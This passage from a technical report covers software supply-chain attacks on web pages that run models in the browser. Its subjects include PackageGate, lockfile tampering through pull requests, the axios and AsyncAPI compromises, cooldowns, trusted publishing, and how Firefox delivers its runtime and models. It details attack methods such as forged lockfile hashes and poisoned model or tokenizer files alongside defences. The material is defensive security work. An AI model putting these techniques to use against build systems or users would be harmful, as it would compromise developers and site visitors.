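`npm install` is for working on a project. It installs the locked versions if the lockfile agrees with `package.json`, which lists the project's dependencies. If they disagree, for example because a developer has raised the runtime's range to `^1.24.0`, npm chooses a version that fits and rewrites the lockfile.

`npm ci`, short for "clean install", is for build servers. npm's documentation says it requires a lockfile, deletes any packages already in the project folder, and never writes to `package.json` or the lockfile. If the two files disagree, it stops with an error. A build server that runs `npm install` instead could put a version on the live site that nobody has reviewed. Many servers delete their working files after each build, so the rewritten lockfile, which would record that version, might be lost.

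Neither command checks whether the recorded version was safe. A project whose lockfile listed DuckDB-Wasm 1.29.1 would have kept that clean version throughout the September 2025 attack. But if a developer first installed the package while 1.29.2 was online, npm would have recorded the malicious version and its hash. Every later `npm ci` would have downloaded the same malware and confirmed that it was unchanged.

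Once npm deletes a malicious version, a clean install normally fails because the archive is gone. But a company's private mirror or a build server's cache may still have a copy, and its hash will match the one in the lockfile. The developer has to install a safe version, commit the new lockfile and rebuild the site.

### Downloads that the lockfile doesn't cover

The lockfile has no entries for files that the browser downloads during a visit. With the default settings of Transformers.js, these include every model file and the copies of the loader script and WASM binary that visitors run.

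Install scripts can also download files, and the lockfile's hash covers the script but not those files. The Node edition of ONNX Runtime, which npm installs along with Transformers.js, has such a script. Its libraries for Nvidia graphics cards are too large for the npm registry, so the version of the script in Microsoft's *onnxruntime-node* downloads them from GitHub on Linux machines with 64-bit Intel or AMD processors. The script checks the server's status code and the file type, then extracts up to four libraries without comparing them with any known hash.

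If the script can't find Nvidia's compiler, it downloads the libraries for version 12 of Nvidia's software by default, so even a build server without a graphics card can receive them. According to ONNX Runtime's *allow installing DLLs from Nuget feed*, Microsoft later moved the downloads to NuGet, its package registry for .NET. An npm lockfile doesn't cover NuGet downloads either.

Visitors never run these libraries, but a build server might load them if it runs a model in Node, for instance to test the site. A project that needs the model only in the browser can set `ONNXRUNTIME_NODE_INSTALL_CUDA` to `skip` to stop the script from downloading anything.

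### PackageGate

In November 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through more than 700 npm packages. Its install scripts stole npm tokens, which it used to infect more packages. The standard advice in security guides then became to block install scripts and commit the lockfile to the project's repository. The security company Koi looked for ways around these defences and found six flaws, which it named PackageGate and made public in early 2026.

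The flaws affected the package managers npm, pnpm, vlt and Bun. Most of the attacks used dependencies that a package manager fetches from outside a package registry, either directly from a Git repository or as an archive from an ordinary web address.

| Package manager | Defence | How it failed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm | Blocking scripts | A Git dependency could include settings that made npm run the attacker's program in place of Git | Closed the report without a fix |
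| pnpm | Blocking scripts | Some scripts in Git dependencies ran during download, before pnpm consulted its list of approved packages | Fixed in 10.26.0 (CVE-2025-69264) |
| vlt | Blocking scripts | A package archive could overwrite programs outside its own folder | Fixed |
| Bun | Blocking scripts | Bun approved packages by name without checking their source | Fixed in 1.3.5 |
| pnpm | Lockfile hashes | pnpm recorded no hash for archives from a web address | Fixed in 10.26.0 (CVE-2025-69263) |
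| vlt | Lockfile hashes | The same | Fixed |

The missing hashes let an attacker's server change a package after a team had reviewed it. The server could send harmless code on the first install, and the lockfile recorded only the package's URL. When the build server later requested the package, the attacker's server could identify the build server by its IP address and send malware, and pnpm had no hash to check the new archive against.

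OSV's *GHSA-7vhp-vf5g-r2fw* (2026), the advisory for this flaw in pnpm, notes that packages from the npm registry were not affected, so the entry for `onnxruntime-web` would still have had its hash. But an attacker who hijacked any package in the project could have published a new release that depended on code at an outside address. Koi had already seen packages with more than 86,000 downloads use such dependencies to hide malware from scanners, in a campaign called PhantomRaven.

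The script flaws let an attacker run code on the developer's computer or the build server. That code could then have replaced the runtime's WASM binary after npm had checked it, or altered the finished site.

### npm's reasons and the changes in version 12

npm closed Koi's report in December 2025. It told Koi that users are "responsible for vetting the content of packages" they install. npm's owner, GitHub, gave a similar reason in SecurityWeek's *‘PackageGate’ Flaws Open JavaScript Ecosystem to Supply Chain Attacks*: anyone who installs a Git dependency trusts everything in that repository.

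This makes some sense. npm has to fetch and prepare a Git dependency before anyone can use it, and the dependency's settings are part of what the developer chose to install. Blocking install scripts also doesn't make a malicious package safe, because its code runs when the developer's program uses it.

But a developer who uses `--ignore-scripts` has asked npm not to run packages' install scripts, and npm listed ways around this option as a focus area in its bug bounty programme. The developer may not have chosen the Git dependency either, since it can be several levels down the dependency tree. And a package such as `onnxruntime-web` normally runs only in visitors' browsers, so blocking code at installation could keep a malicious version from running on the build server.

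In February 2026, GitHub added an `--allow-git` option to npm 11.10.0 that lets developers refuse Git dependencies, though npm still accepted them by default. GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) acknowledged that settings in a Git dependency could run arbitrary code even with `--ignore-scripts`.

Version 12 of npm, released in July, no longer accepts Git dependencies or archives from outside web addresses, or runs install scripts, unless the project allows them, as GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) explains. GitHub's earlier *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) states that refusing Git dependencies closes the path Koi reported. npm therefore blocked the attack by default about seven months after receiving the report, but people with older versions still have to change the settings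 themselves.

In the browser demo's project, npm 12 would block the install scripts of `onnxruntime-node`, `protobufjs`, `esbuild` and `sharp` until the developer approved them. `npm approve-scripts` saves the approvals in `package.json`. According to npm's manual, the `allow-scripts` setting identifies a package by its source instead of the name written in the package, which avoids the mistake Koi found in Bun.

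These defaults stop attacks that run during installation, but, as heise online's *npm tackles its riskiest security issues* points out, they don't stop malicious code in a package's ordinary files. The malicious code in the DuckDB-Wasm release ran in visitors' browsers, so npm 12 would still have installed the release.

### Later flaws in pnpm

pnpm had two more problems with lockfile hashes in June 2026. One concerned Git dependencies hosted on GitHub. pnpm stored no hash for their archives, so whoever controlled GitHub's download server could replace them, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-48995* (2026). The January advisory had already listed Git-hosted packages among those affected, so the first repair was apparently incomplete. Snyk's *Missing Support for Integrity Check* (2026) gives 10.33.4 and 11.0.7 as the fixed versions.

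The second flaw was more serious for a site that uses only registry packages. If a registry sent an archive that didn't match the lockfile, plain `pnpm install` reported the mismatch, then accepted the new archive, wrote its hash into the lockfile and finished as if the install had succeeded. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-50573* (2026), this happened outside pnpm's "frozen" mode, which forbids changes to the lockfile much as `npm ci` does. To exploit this, an attacker would have needed control of the registry or a company's private mirror. pnpm fixed the flaw in versions 10.34.0 and 11.4.0.

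### Tampering with the lockfile in a pull request

An attacker can also change the lockfile itself. Many projects let outsiders propose changes through pull requests, which a maintainer reviews. In Snyk's *Why npm lockfiles can be a security blindspot for injecting malicious modules*, the developer Liran Tal showed how to hide an attack in a pull request. He edited a lockfile so that version 2.1.1 of `ms`, a small package for converting times, came from his own GitHub repository instead of the registry.

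Reviewers can easily miss such an edit. Bram.us (2020) notes that GitHub sometimes hides lockfile changes because they tend to be long, and doubts that many people read them closely even when GitHub shows them.

An attacker could target the browser demo by changing `resolved` in the runtime's lockfile entry to the address of a poisoned archive, and `integrity` to that archive's hash. The version number and `package.json` would stay the same. The hash check would pass because the attacker had supplied both the archive and the expected hash.

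npm 12 should refuse an archive on the attacker's own server by default, because it accepts archives only from the configured registry's host. But the attacker could publish the poisoned package on npm under a similar name and use that address.

Tal wrote a free tool, lockfile-lint, to catch these edits. It can reject entries whose archives come from unapproved hosts or don't use HTTPS, according to ecosyste.ms' *lockfile-lint*. It can also check that each address belongs to the package named in the entry. GitLab's *CVE-2025-4759* (2025) reports that before version 5.9.2 of the tool's underlying library, an attacker could evade that check by extending the package's name. Tal explains in *lockfile-lint* that pnpm's lockfiles are less exposed to this trick because they don't record where a registry package's archive is.

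The most direct test is to get the expected hash from the registry with `npm view onnxruntime-web@1.23.2 dist.integrity`, which a build job can compare with the lockfile. A lockfile entry is particularly suspicious if its hash has changed but its version hasn't, because npm doesn't let publishers alter a released version. A maintainer can also decline lockfile changes from strangers and run the update command themselves.

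### A manifest for model and runtime files

The simplest way to extend this protection to model files is to keep a second list beside the lockfile. It needs an entry for each file that the browser downloads, with its source, its exact version or commit, and its hash. The dots stand for the values left out:

```json
{
  "tokenizer.json": {
    "source": "Xenova/distilbert-base-uncased-finetuned-sst-2-english",
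    "revision": "…",
    "sha256": "…"
  },
  "ort-wasm-simd-threaded.asyncify.wasm": {
    "source": "onnxruntime-web",
    "revision": "1.26.0-dev.20260416-b7804b056c",
    "sha256": "…"
  }
}
```

A site that serves its own copies can check them against this list in every build. If visitors download the files from elsewhere, the build can put the hashes into the page's code for the browser to enforce.

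No special software is necessary for self-hosted files. Most Linux systems include `sha256sum`, which can write a plain list of hashes and later check the files against it:

```text
sha256sum models/* runtime/* > model-files.sha256
sha256sum --check model-files.sha256
```

The second command fails if any listed file is missing or different, which can stop the build. It ignores files that aren't on the list, so the build should copy only listed files to the server. The OpenSSF model signing tool also produces a list of hashes, and if developers sign their chosen copy, the signature protects the list itself. DVC, a tool for tracking large data files, records hashes too, but it uses MD5 by default. Researchers have been able to construct different files with the same MD5 hash since 2004, so SHA-256 is a better choice.

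A team with a private npm registry can instead publish a small model as a package. The ordinary lockfile then covers the weights, graph and tokenizer file in one archive, as it does the runtime's WASM binary. Large models may exceed the registry's size limit.

The developer has to renew different parts of the manifest after different updates:

- A new version of Transformers.js may request a different build of the runtime, so the loader script and WASM binary need new hashes.
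- A new model commit means checking every file in the model again, including small ones such as `tokenizer_config.json`.
- Switching to another quantization or from the processor to the graphics chip can make the page request files that aren't yet on the list.

A script can update the runtime's hashes from the copy that `npm ci` has checked, as long as it picks the copy that matches the browser's download. Model files have no such checked copy, so somebody has to compare the new files with the old ones before recording their hashes. If the build downloads whatever is on `main` and writes a new manifest each time, it will accept a poisoned file, much as pnpm did when it rewrote its lockfile after a mismatch. The command that updates the manifest should be separate from the one that checks it, and the build server should run only the check.

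### AI bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a product's software components. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) extends this to models, and can describe a model's training data, licence and intended use. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main SBOM formats, both support models and have fields for hashes.

An AIBOM can replace the manifest only if it lists every file with its own hash and the build checks the files against those hashes. One entry for the whole model isn't enough, because an attacker can alter the tokenizer file or chat template separately.

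Some tools generate an AIBOM largely from the description on a model's public page. The result is useful for tracking licences but gives little information about security. Such a tool could have produced a respectable-looking AIBOM for the fake Privacy Filter, which used a copied description.

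## Update tools: the axios compromise of March 2026

A lockfile keeps a project on the dependency versions it already has until someone updates the file. Many projects leave these updates to a bot, which can pick up a malicious release before anyone has examined it. On 31 March 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions of axios, a JavaScript library that sends requests to servers and has more than 100 million downloads a week. Both versions stayed on npm for about three hours.

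### Three hours on npm

The attack began about two weeks earlier, when somebody posing as the founder of a real company contacted Jason Saayman, the lead maintainer of axios. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) reproduces parts of Saayman's post-mortem. The attacker invited him to a convincing Slack workspace with fake staff profiles, then to a Microsoft Teams call with what looked like a group of people. During the call, he saw a message saying that something on his system was out of date. The update he installed was a remote access trojan (RAT), a program that lets somebody else control the computer. The two-factor authentication on his npm account didn't stop the attacker, who already had access to his machine.

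The times below come from the post-mortem and from Tafani-Dereeper's *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 March, 05:57 | The attacker publishes `plain-crypto-js` 4.2.0, probably a harmless copy of the library `crypto-js` |
| 30 March, 23:59 | Version 4.2.1 of `plain-crypto-js` adds an install script |
| 31 March, 00:21 | axios 1.14.1 appears, with `plain-crypto-js` as a new dependency |
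| 01:00 | axios 0.30.4 brings the same dependency to projects on the older 0.x line |
| About 01:00 | First detections by outsiders |
| 01:38 | Another maintainer, DigitalBrainJS, proposes marking the versions as deprecated |
| 02:19 to 03:00 | A researcher from the security company StepSecurity reports the attack on GitHub three times. The attacker deletes the first two reports from Saayman's account |
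| 03:15 | npm removes both versions of axios |

Tafani-Dereeper puts the removal at about 03:40. Because Saayman's account had higher permissions, DigitalBrainJS couldn't lock the attacker out and had to ask npm to step in.

The code of axios 1.14.1 was identical to that of 1.14.0, and none of it used `plain-crypto-js`. The attacker needed the extra package only for its install script, which npm ran automatically. The script downloaded a remote-access trojan for macOS, Windows or Linux, then deleted itself and replaced the package's `package.json` with a clean copy, so a developer who looked in the folder afterwards would have found no install script.

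The Windows and Linux versions had bugs. On Windows, the program never called its main function. On Linux, it sent the attacker a list of the user's files and then crashed if it was running in a container, as it would be on many build servers.

A web page built with axios 1.14.1 would have worked normally and done its visitors no direct harm. They were still at risk, because an attacker who controls a developer's computer can alter the site, including its WASM binary and model files.

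### How a bot installs a release

Dependabot, which belongs to GitHub, and Renovate, an open-source alternative, both turn a new release into a lockfile change in four steps:

1. The bot reads the project's dependencies on a schedule and asks the registry for newer versions.
2. It writes the new version into a copy of the lockfile, along with the new archive's address and hash.
3. It opens a pull request, and the project's tests run with the new version installed.
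4. A maintainer merges the change, or a rule merges it automatically if the tests pass.

axios 1.14.1 would have passed most projects' tests, because its code was the same as before. Neither the hash in the new lockfile nor `npm audit` would have given a warning about such a new release. With the npm versions of the time, the install script could also run in step 3, on the test server, before anybody decided whether to merge.

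Whether a bot found the release depended mainly on how often the bot checked for updates. Based on the times in the post-mortem, axios 1.14.1 was online for 2 hours and 54 minutes. A bot that checks once a day at a random time had about a 12% chance of checking in that period, and one that checks weekly had less than a 2% chance. An automatic merge also required the tests to finish before npm removed the version, because a clean install would normally have failed after that.

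Earlier research found that 56.2% of Dependabot schedules were daily (cited in Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026, *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*). Third-party tools automatically merged 8.17% of Dependabot's pull requests.

Projects without a bot could also install the release. Without a lockfile, a project that specified `^1.13.6` could install 1.14.1, but one that specified `~1.13.4` could not, because the tilde allows only bug-fix releases within 1.13. Tafani-Dereeper shows the log of one build job that installed the malicious version at 03:04, more than two and a half hours after it appeared.

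### The arithmetic of a cooldown

A cooldown is a rule that a project may not install a new version until it has been public for a set time. If npm removes a malicious release before the wait is over, the project never installs it. Otherwise, the project is at risk for the remaining time:

```text
time at risk = max(0, time online − wait)
```

The table applies this to axios 1.14.1 and to an imaginary release that stays online for three days.

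| Wait | Earliest installation of axios 1.14.1 (UTC) | Time at risk from axios | Time at risk from the three-day release |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 March, 00:21 | 2.9 hours | 72 hours |
| One day | 1 April, 00:21 | None | 48 hours |
| Seven days | 7 April, 00:21 | None | None |

A one-day wait would have avoided axios with 21 hours to spare. It would also have avoided the malicious DuckDB release.

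Two reviews of past attacks suggest that most are short. Nesbitt's *package managers need to cool down* (2026) summarises a study of ten supply-chain attacks by the engineer William Woodruff, who found that eight had a window of less than a week. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* describes a review of 21 well-known incidents between 2018 and 2026, and concludes that a cooldown could have filtered out most of the short-lived releases.

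Both reviews cover only famous attacks that were discovered, so they probably overstate how quickly people find malware. Woodruff's ten attacks included the XZ backdoor of 2024, which went unnoticed for about five weeks, so a seven-day wait would only have postponed its installation. GitHub acknowledges that a cooldown does little against dormant backdoors or a compromised build system.

### Late fixes and free riders

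A cooldown delays security fixes and other good releases as well as bad ones. Dependabot mostly avoids this problem by applying its cooldown only to routine version updates. When an advisory covers a version that the project uses, Dependabot proposes the fix immediately. GitHub's *Tame Dependabot* (2024) warns that this works only if the project has turned on security updates. The cooldown still delays fixes released without an advisory.

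Two readers argued, without measurements, about the risk of delaying updates in the comments on Brockmeier's *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (2026), an article for the Linux news site LWN. One wrote that AI models can quickly recognise a security fix and produce an exploit from it, so users have to update at once. The other replied that attackers don't have the resources to probe every site on the first day, and that many sites could accept a week's delay.

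How soon a page that runs a model needs a security fix depends on the flaw. If the page loads only one model and checks its hash, a memory error that only a malformed ONNX file can trigger is not urgent. A flaw in the sanitizer for the model's output may need a fix the same day.

The other main objection concerns who will find malware if everybody waits. Cal Paterson argues in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that the people who install new releases immediately become "unpaid, inadvertent beta testers" for everyone else. Woodruff replies that cooldown users mostly depend on security companies, which make money by finding malware quickly and don't need to wait for victims. He also expects that some developers will always want the newest version.

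The axios timeline largely supports Woodruff's argument. Outsiders detected the attack about 40 minutes after the first malicious release, and an employee of a security company reported it on GitHub. Scanners also detected the September 2025 campaign quickly, although crashed builds and an attentive user helped.

His argument is weaker for malware that does nothing during installation. Datadog notes that such code takes longer to discover, and that attackers may delay its execution until the cooldown has passed. An altered classifier that mislabels one phrase could go undetected for longer than any practical cooldown.

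In the spring of 2026, waiting before updating was still far from universal. Tanaka and colleagues found that 135 of 1,462 popular repositories adopted Dependabot's cooldown in its first ten months. Seven days was the most common choice, making up 64.3% of the general delays that projects had set. A warning from a security checking tool prompted 43 of the 75 adoptions made purely for security. Dependabot has since made a three-day wait the default, so many more projects now wait without having decided to.

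Paterson would prefer an upload queue, in which the registry itself holds every new release for a while before distributing it. Scanners could examine the release during that time, and maintainers would get a notice of any version they hadn't published. Woodruff agrees this would be better but thinks it would be hard to introduce, because developers are used to instant releases.

npm has since added an optional version of the idea. With staged publishing, available since May 2026, a release stays private until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. According to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), the maintainer can now approve it only after npm has finished scanning it for malware.

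### Cooldown settings

| Tool | Default wait | Setting for seven days |
|---|---|---|
| npm, from 11.10.0 | None | `min-release-age=7` in `.npmrc` |
| pnpm 11 | 24 hours | `minimumReleaseAge: 10080` in `pnpm-workspace.yaml` |
| Renovate, from 42 | Three days for npm packages, in the preset `config:best-practices` | `"minimumReleaseAge": "7 days"` in `renovate.json` |
| Dependabot | Three days for version updates | `default-days: 7` under `cooldown` in `.github/dependabot.yml` |

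GitHub announced Dependabot's default cooldown on 14 July in *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). The source for Renovate's default is a comment in BlackEco's forum thread *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*. Renovate had offered a waiting period since 2019, but for a different reason. npm lets authors withdraw a release within 72 hours, which could break the build of a project that had already adopted it.

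npm measures the cooldown in days and pnpm measures it in minutes, so a developer who copies the value 7 from an npm configuration to a pnpm one gets a cooldown of seven minutes instead of seven days.

A cooldown set in an update bot delays only the bot's own updates. If a developer runs `npm install axios`, npm fetches the newest version unless npm has its own waiting period, so a project needs both settings.

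### Install scripts and the AsyncAPI attack

npm 12, released on 8 July 2026, blocks unapproved install scripts. This would have stopped the axios attack, because the malware could start only from an install script.

npm 12 also blocks a less obvious route. If a package contains a file named `binding.gyp`, older versions of npm assume that it needs compiling and start the build, even if the package lists no install script. Gooding (2026), in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*, reports that attackers had already used such files to get past scanners.

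By default, npm prints a warning about a skipped script and completes the installation. A package that needed the script may then fail when the program tries to load it. The setting `strict-allow-scripts` makes npm stop with an error instead, which suits a build server. Before approving anything, the developer can run `npm approve-scripts --allow-scripts-pending` to list the waiting scripts and the command that starts each one. The list doesn't show what the scripts do, such as which servers they contact.

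Six days after the release of npm 12, an attacker published five malicious versions of four packages from AsyncAPI, a project for describing how programs exchange messages. Microsoft found that none of the packages had an install script. Blocking install scripts made no difference because the attacker had put the code in ordinary source files, such as `index.js`, which run when a program imports the package.

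The code started a hidden Node process, which downloaded a larger program and gave the attacker remote control. The program also had functions for stealing passwords and spreading to other packages, but the attacker had switched them off.

A web page imports its libraries on every visit, so malicious code in Transformers.js or the JavaScript of ONNX Runtime Web could run in the visitor's browser, even though the page can't start a Node process. A cooldown on new releases can help regardless of how the malware starts, and Microsoft recommends npm's `min-release-age` setting. But the cooldown has to be longer than the time scanners need to notice code that does nothing during installation.

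### Trusted publishing and provenance

An npm token that never expires is useful to a thief for as long as nobody revokes it. Trusted publishing replaces it with a temporary credential, as GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) explains:

1. The maintainer tells npm which repository and which workflow file may publish the package. A workflow file lists the steps of an automated job.
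2. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed token that identifies the repository and the workflow.
3. npm compares the token with the maintainer's settings and returns a publishing credential, which expires within minutes.

If the repository and the package are both public, the job also produces a provenance attestation that records the package's origin. A developer can check the signatures of installed packages with `npm audit signatures`.

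These records contained a clear warning about axios. The entry for version 1.14.0 listed GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service, as the trusted publisher. The entry for 1.14.1 listed no trusted publisher, only Saayman's account with a new email address. npm accepted the release anyway because the account could still publish directly. pnpm's `trustPolicy: no-downgrade` setting refuses a release with weaker evidence of its origin than earlier ones. The warning was less clear for the 0.x line because its genuine releases also used a long-lived token.

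According to GitHub, npm has made high-impact accounts read-only for 72 hours after a change of email address or the use of a recovery code since June 2026. The axios attacker changed the account's email address before publishing 1.14.1, so this rule would probably have blocked the release.

Provenance doesn't protect users when an attacker gets into the official build. In the AsyncAPI attack, a pull request from a stranger triggered a workflow that ran the stranger's code with the project's permissions. Somebody had demonstrated this weakness in April, but a proposed fix was still under review in July. The attacker could soon commit as the project's bot. The normal release workflow then built the malicious packages and published them through trusted publishing, with valid attestations. The attestations were accurate because the packages came from AsyncAPI's repositories, but nobody there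 had authorised the commits.

Similar attacks occurred before and after the axios compromise. On 1 June, attackers used a stolen maintainer account to publish more than 30 Red Hat packages with valid provenance. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* explains that the attackers put a counterfeit release workflow on temporary branches, without touching the protected `main` branch. npm checked the workflow's filename but not its branch. In August, attackers published ten malicious versions of OpenAPI React Query Codegen, a tool that generates code for web applications. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that all ten had valid provenance.

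In October, Bloom Security described a flaw in trusted publishing. npm had identified the approved repository by its name instead of the permanent number GitHub also gives each repository. If a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, a stranger could create a new one under the old name, add a workflow file with the right filename and publish the package. Re-registered account names on Hugging Face had created much the same problem for models. According to *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026), Bloom tested the method on its own package and counted more than 1,500 exposed packages.

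Most of these packages were small, averaging several hundred downloads a month. Nobody knows whether an attacker used the flaw. Bloom reported it in June, and GitHub announced a change on 2 October. A new configuration now expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer uses it, and the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub has not said whether it tied older configurations to their repositories.

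Developers can learn more from an attestation by comparing it with the previous release's. The repository, branch and workflow should normally be the same. This comparison would have exposed the temporary branches in the Red Hat attack, but not the AsyncAPI attack, because its malicious commits were on the usual release branches. If a repository has been re-registered, its name will match and only its permanent number will differ.

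### Keeping an inference stack in step

An update bot treats `onnxruntime-web` as one package with one version number, but a page that runs a model depends on several compatible files. The runtime's JavaScript, loader script and WASM binary should come from the same build. The runtime must also support the version of the ONNX operations that the model uses. The tokenizer file has to match the weights, or the model will receive the wrong token IDs.

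Suppose a developer uses ONNX Runtime Web directly and has written the location of its binary into the source code, with the server's name shortened here:

```js
ort.env.wasm.wasmPaths = '…/npm/onnxruntime-web@1.23.2/dist/';
```

When Dependabot finds a newer version of the package, it updates `package.json` and the lockfile, but it doesn't read the jsDelivr address in the source code. After the merge, the site sends visitors the new JavaScript, which downloads the old loader and binary from that address, and the runtime may fail to start.

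Tests can easily miss this because many projects run them in Node, where the library may load a different edition of the runtime and never request the file from jsDelivr. The update would then merge automatically, and a visitor would be the first to see the error. At least one test should open the page in a real browser and run a prediction.

The result may be worse if the old binary still works. When an update fixes a flaw in the C++ engine, Dependabot closes its alert as soon as the lockfile contains the new version, but visitors keep running the flawed binary.

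An address with a moving tag such as `@dev` causes the opposite problem. The project's visitors download the latest development build as soon as the CDN has it, even if the project itself waits seven days before installing a new package.

By default, Transformers.js avoids the mismatch by requesting the build that matches its own copy of the runtime. Developers who use ONNX Runtime Web directly can avoid it by copying the loader and binary from the installed package during every build. A single lockfile entry then determines all three files, so the same cooldown covers them.

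If the address has to stay in the source code, Renovate can track it with a custom rule. Dependabot has no equivalent. This rule searches the project's JavaScript for the version number in the address and looks for newer versions on npm:

```json
{
  "customManagers": [{
    "customType": "regex",
    "managerFilePatterns": ["/^src/.*\\.js$/"],
    "matchStrings": ["onnxruntime-web@(?<currentValue>[^/]+)/dist"],
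    "depNameTemplate": "onnxruntime-web",
    "datasourceTemplate": "npm"
  }]
}
```

Renovate can then propose the new address together with the package update. The rule doesn't update any hashes the page uses to check the binary, so the developer also has to run the script that renews them.

Dependabot and Renovate also don't recognize a commit ID in the `revision` option as a model version, so neither proposes a newer commit when the model's owner fixes a fault. A custom Renovate rule can track the model's Git repository on Hugging Face. The rule should open a pull request but not merge it, because ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor in the weights.

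A cooldown is also harder to enforce for models. npm records when it received each release, but the date in a Git commit is set by whoever makes it, so an attacker can backdate it. The developer can instead count the days from when the bot first detected the commit. Even then, waiting protects models less than packages, because the companies that examine new npm releases within minutes are looking for malicious code, and an altered `tokenizer.json` contains none.

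## How Firefox delivers its own inference runtime and models

Browser makers also have to deliver runtimes and models safely. Firefox runs several models on the user's own computer, for instance to describe the images in a PDF or to group related tabs. Mozilla built the Firefox AI Runtime, which runs these models, from parts that many web pages use. Ziadé (2025), in *Two Years of Building AI in Firefox*, names ONNX Runtime and Transformers.js as the runtime's two core technologies. The runtime can also use wllama, the WebAssembly build of llama.cpp.

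### The WASM binary and its hash

Mozilla leaves the WASM binaries out of the Firefox installer to keep the first download small. According to Mozilla's *Architecture*, the browser first gets a record from Remote Settings, Mozilla's service for sending data to installed copies of Firefox between releases. The record contains the binary's CDN address, filename, size and hash.

The code that Mozilla had published by September 2025 then works as follows:

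1. Firefox looks for a copy of the binary in its private storage.
2. If there is none, it downloads the binary from the CDN and saves it there.
3. It compares the file's size and SHA-256 hash with the record.
4. If they match, it passes the binary to the inference process. If a stored copy fails the check, Firefox downloads a new one. If a new download fails, it stops with an error.

According to the documentation, Firefox checks a file's hash before caching it, but the code saves the file first. This makes little difference, because Firefox repeats the check every time it loads the stored copy. On an ordinary web page, Transformers.js loads cached files without any check.

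The loader script is part of Firefox's source code and ships with the browser rather than coming from the CDN. An intruder at the CDN could therefore replace only the binary, which has a hash, and not the script that controls what the binary can do.

Firefox's code also sets the major version of the binary it accepts. For ONNX Runtime, this was 5 in September 2025. Remote Settings can supply a newer build within that major version, but not one made for a different loader.

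### Who can change the expected hash

An attacker who could edit the record could supply a poisoned binary and a hash to match. Mozilla makes this difficult by requiring two people to approve each change and then signing the result. Mozilla's *Multi Signoff Workflow* describes the approval:

1. An editor changes the record in a working copy and requests a review.
2. A reviewer can try the change in a browser, then approves or declines it.
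3. If the reviewer approves, the server signs the new data and publishes it.

Each collection of records has its own editors and reviewers, so Mozilla can let someone change the runtime's hash without letting them change the list of permitted model sources.

The signature covers the whole collection, so an attacker can't remove one record or insert an old one without invalidating the signature. Mozilla's *ADR 0001*, a design document for another Firefox service, says that signed collections are valid only for a limited time. This limit makes it harder for an attacker to keep sending users an old collection that lists a flawed binary.

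Firefox checks the signature when it synchronises the records. The signature comes with a chain of certificates, usually three, ending in a Mozilla root certificate. Mozilla's *Content Signature* explains that Firefox accepts the signature only if the chain leads to this root and the signing certificate was issued for the right service. A CDN's HTTPS certificate would fail both tests, and a certificate that Mozilla had issued for a different Firefox service would fail only the second.

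Firefox once read the hash of the signature check's trusted root certificate from an ordinary preference, so anyone who could change a user's preferences could disable the check. Mozilla's *Signature verifier relies on preference for hash of root certificate* records the fix, which reached users in Firefox 102. Signatures on the records still can't stop malware that already controls the user's computer from altering Firefox itself.

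To send a poisoned runtime to Firefox users, an attacker would have to compromise both an editor and a reviewer, the signing service, or the machine that builds the binary. The attack on DuckDB required only one maintainer's npm login.

### Builds that outsiders could repeat

Neither the signature nor the review proves that the binary matches its source code. To address this, Mozilla provides build scripts that use Docker, a tool that runs a build inside a specified software environment. The scripts are in Firefox's public source code, and Mozilla writes that the binaries "should be fully buildable in a reproducible way" from that code.

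"Should" describes an aim, because using the same tools isn't enough to make a build reproducible. Mozilla's documentation doesn't mention anyone outside the organisation rebuilding a binary and getting the same hash.

An outsider could check a runtime file by running its script and comparing the result with the hash in its public record. Mozilla's website *Firefox AI Runtime* lists the current files. Without such a check, Firefox users have to trust Mozilla's build machine, much as users of ONNX Runtime Web have to trust Microsoft's.

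### Model revisions and permitted sources

Mozilla stores model files on its own model hub or on Hugging Face. Remote Settings supplies only the model's name, its revision and some options. Mozilla's *Models management* gives the example of the PDF feature's record, which specifies revision `v0.5.0` of `mozilla/distilvit`. If Mozilla changes the revision in the record, Firefox downloads the new version without a browser update.

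A revision such as `v0.5.0` is less secure than a commit ID. On Hugging Face it is a Git tag, which the repository's owner can move to another commit. On Mozilla's hub it is a folder, and somebody with access could replace its files. The signature on the record guarantees that Firefox requests `v0.5.0` but does not verify its contents.

Firefox also restricts where models can come from. Before it downloads a file, it checks the address against a list in Remote Settings. The address must begin with an allowed prefix and must not begin with a denied one. Mozilla's *Running the pipeline API* shows that a prefix can cover a whole hub, one organisation on Hugging Face, one model or one version of a model. Developers can turn the restriction off with the environment variable `MOZ_ALLOW_EXTERNAL_ML_HUB`.

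The allowed sources in Mozilla's documentation include Mozilla's own hub and the Hugging Face accounts `Mozilla` and `Xenova`. Firefox would have blocked the fake Privacy Filter, which came from an account called `Open-OSS`, unless Mozilla had added that account. But because the allowed prefix covers all of `Xenova`, anyone who stole that account's token could upload a model that Firefox would accept.

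The deny list lets Mozilla react after an attack. In the code Mozilla had published by March 2026, Firefox refuses to load a model from a denied address even if it already has a copy, which it tries to delete. A website, by contrast, can't reach its visitors' stored files until they return.

### No hash for the model files

According to Mozilla's documentation, Firefox records each model file's size, revision and ETag, a label that a web server gives to one version of a file. The documentation does not mention a hash, and the March 2026 code does not check model files against one. Firefox saves these files with the same function it uses for the WASM binary. That function checks a file's hash and size if it is given expected values, but the model code supplies neither.

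The ETag can't substitute for an integrity check, because a server that sends a poisoned file can also send any ETag with it. Firefox compares ETags only when the revision is `main`, to find out whether the hub has a newer file. For any other revision, it uses the stored copy if there is one.

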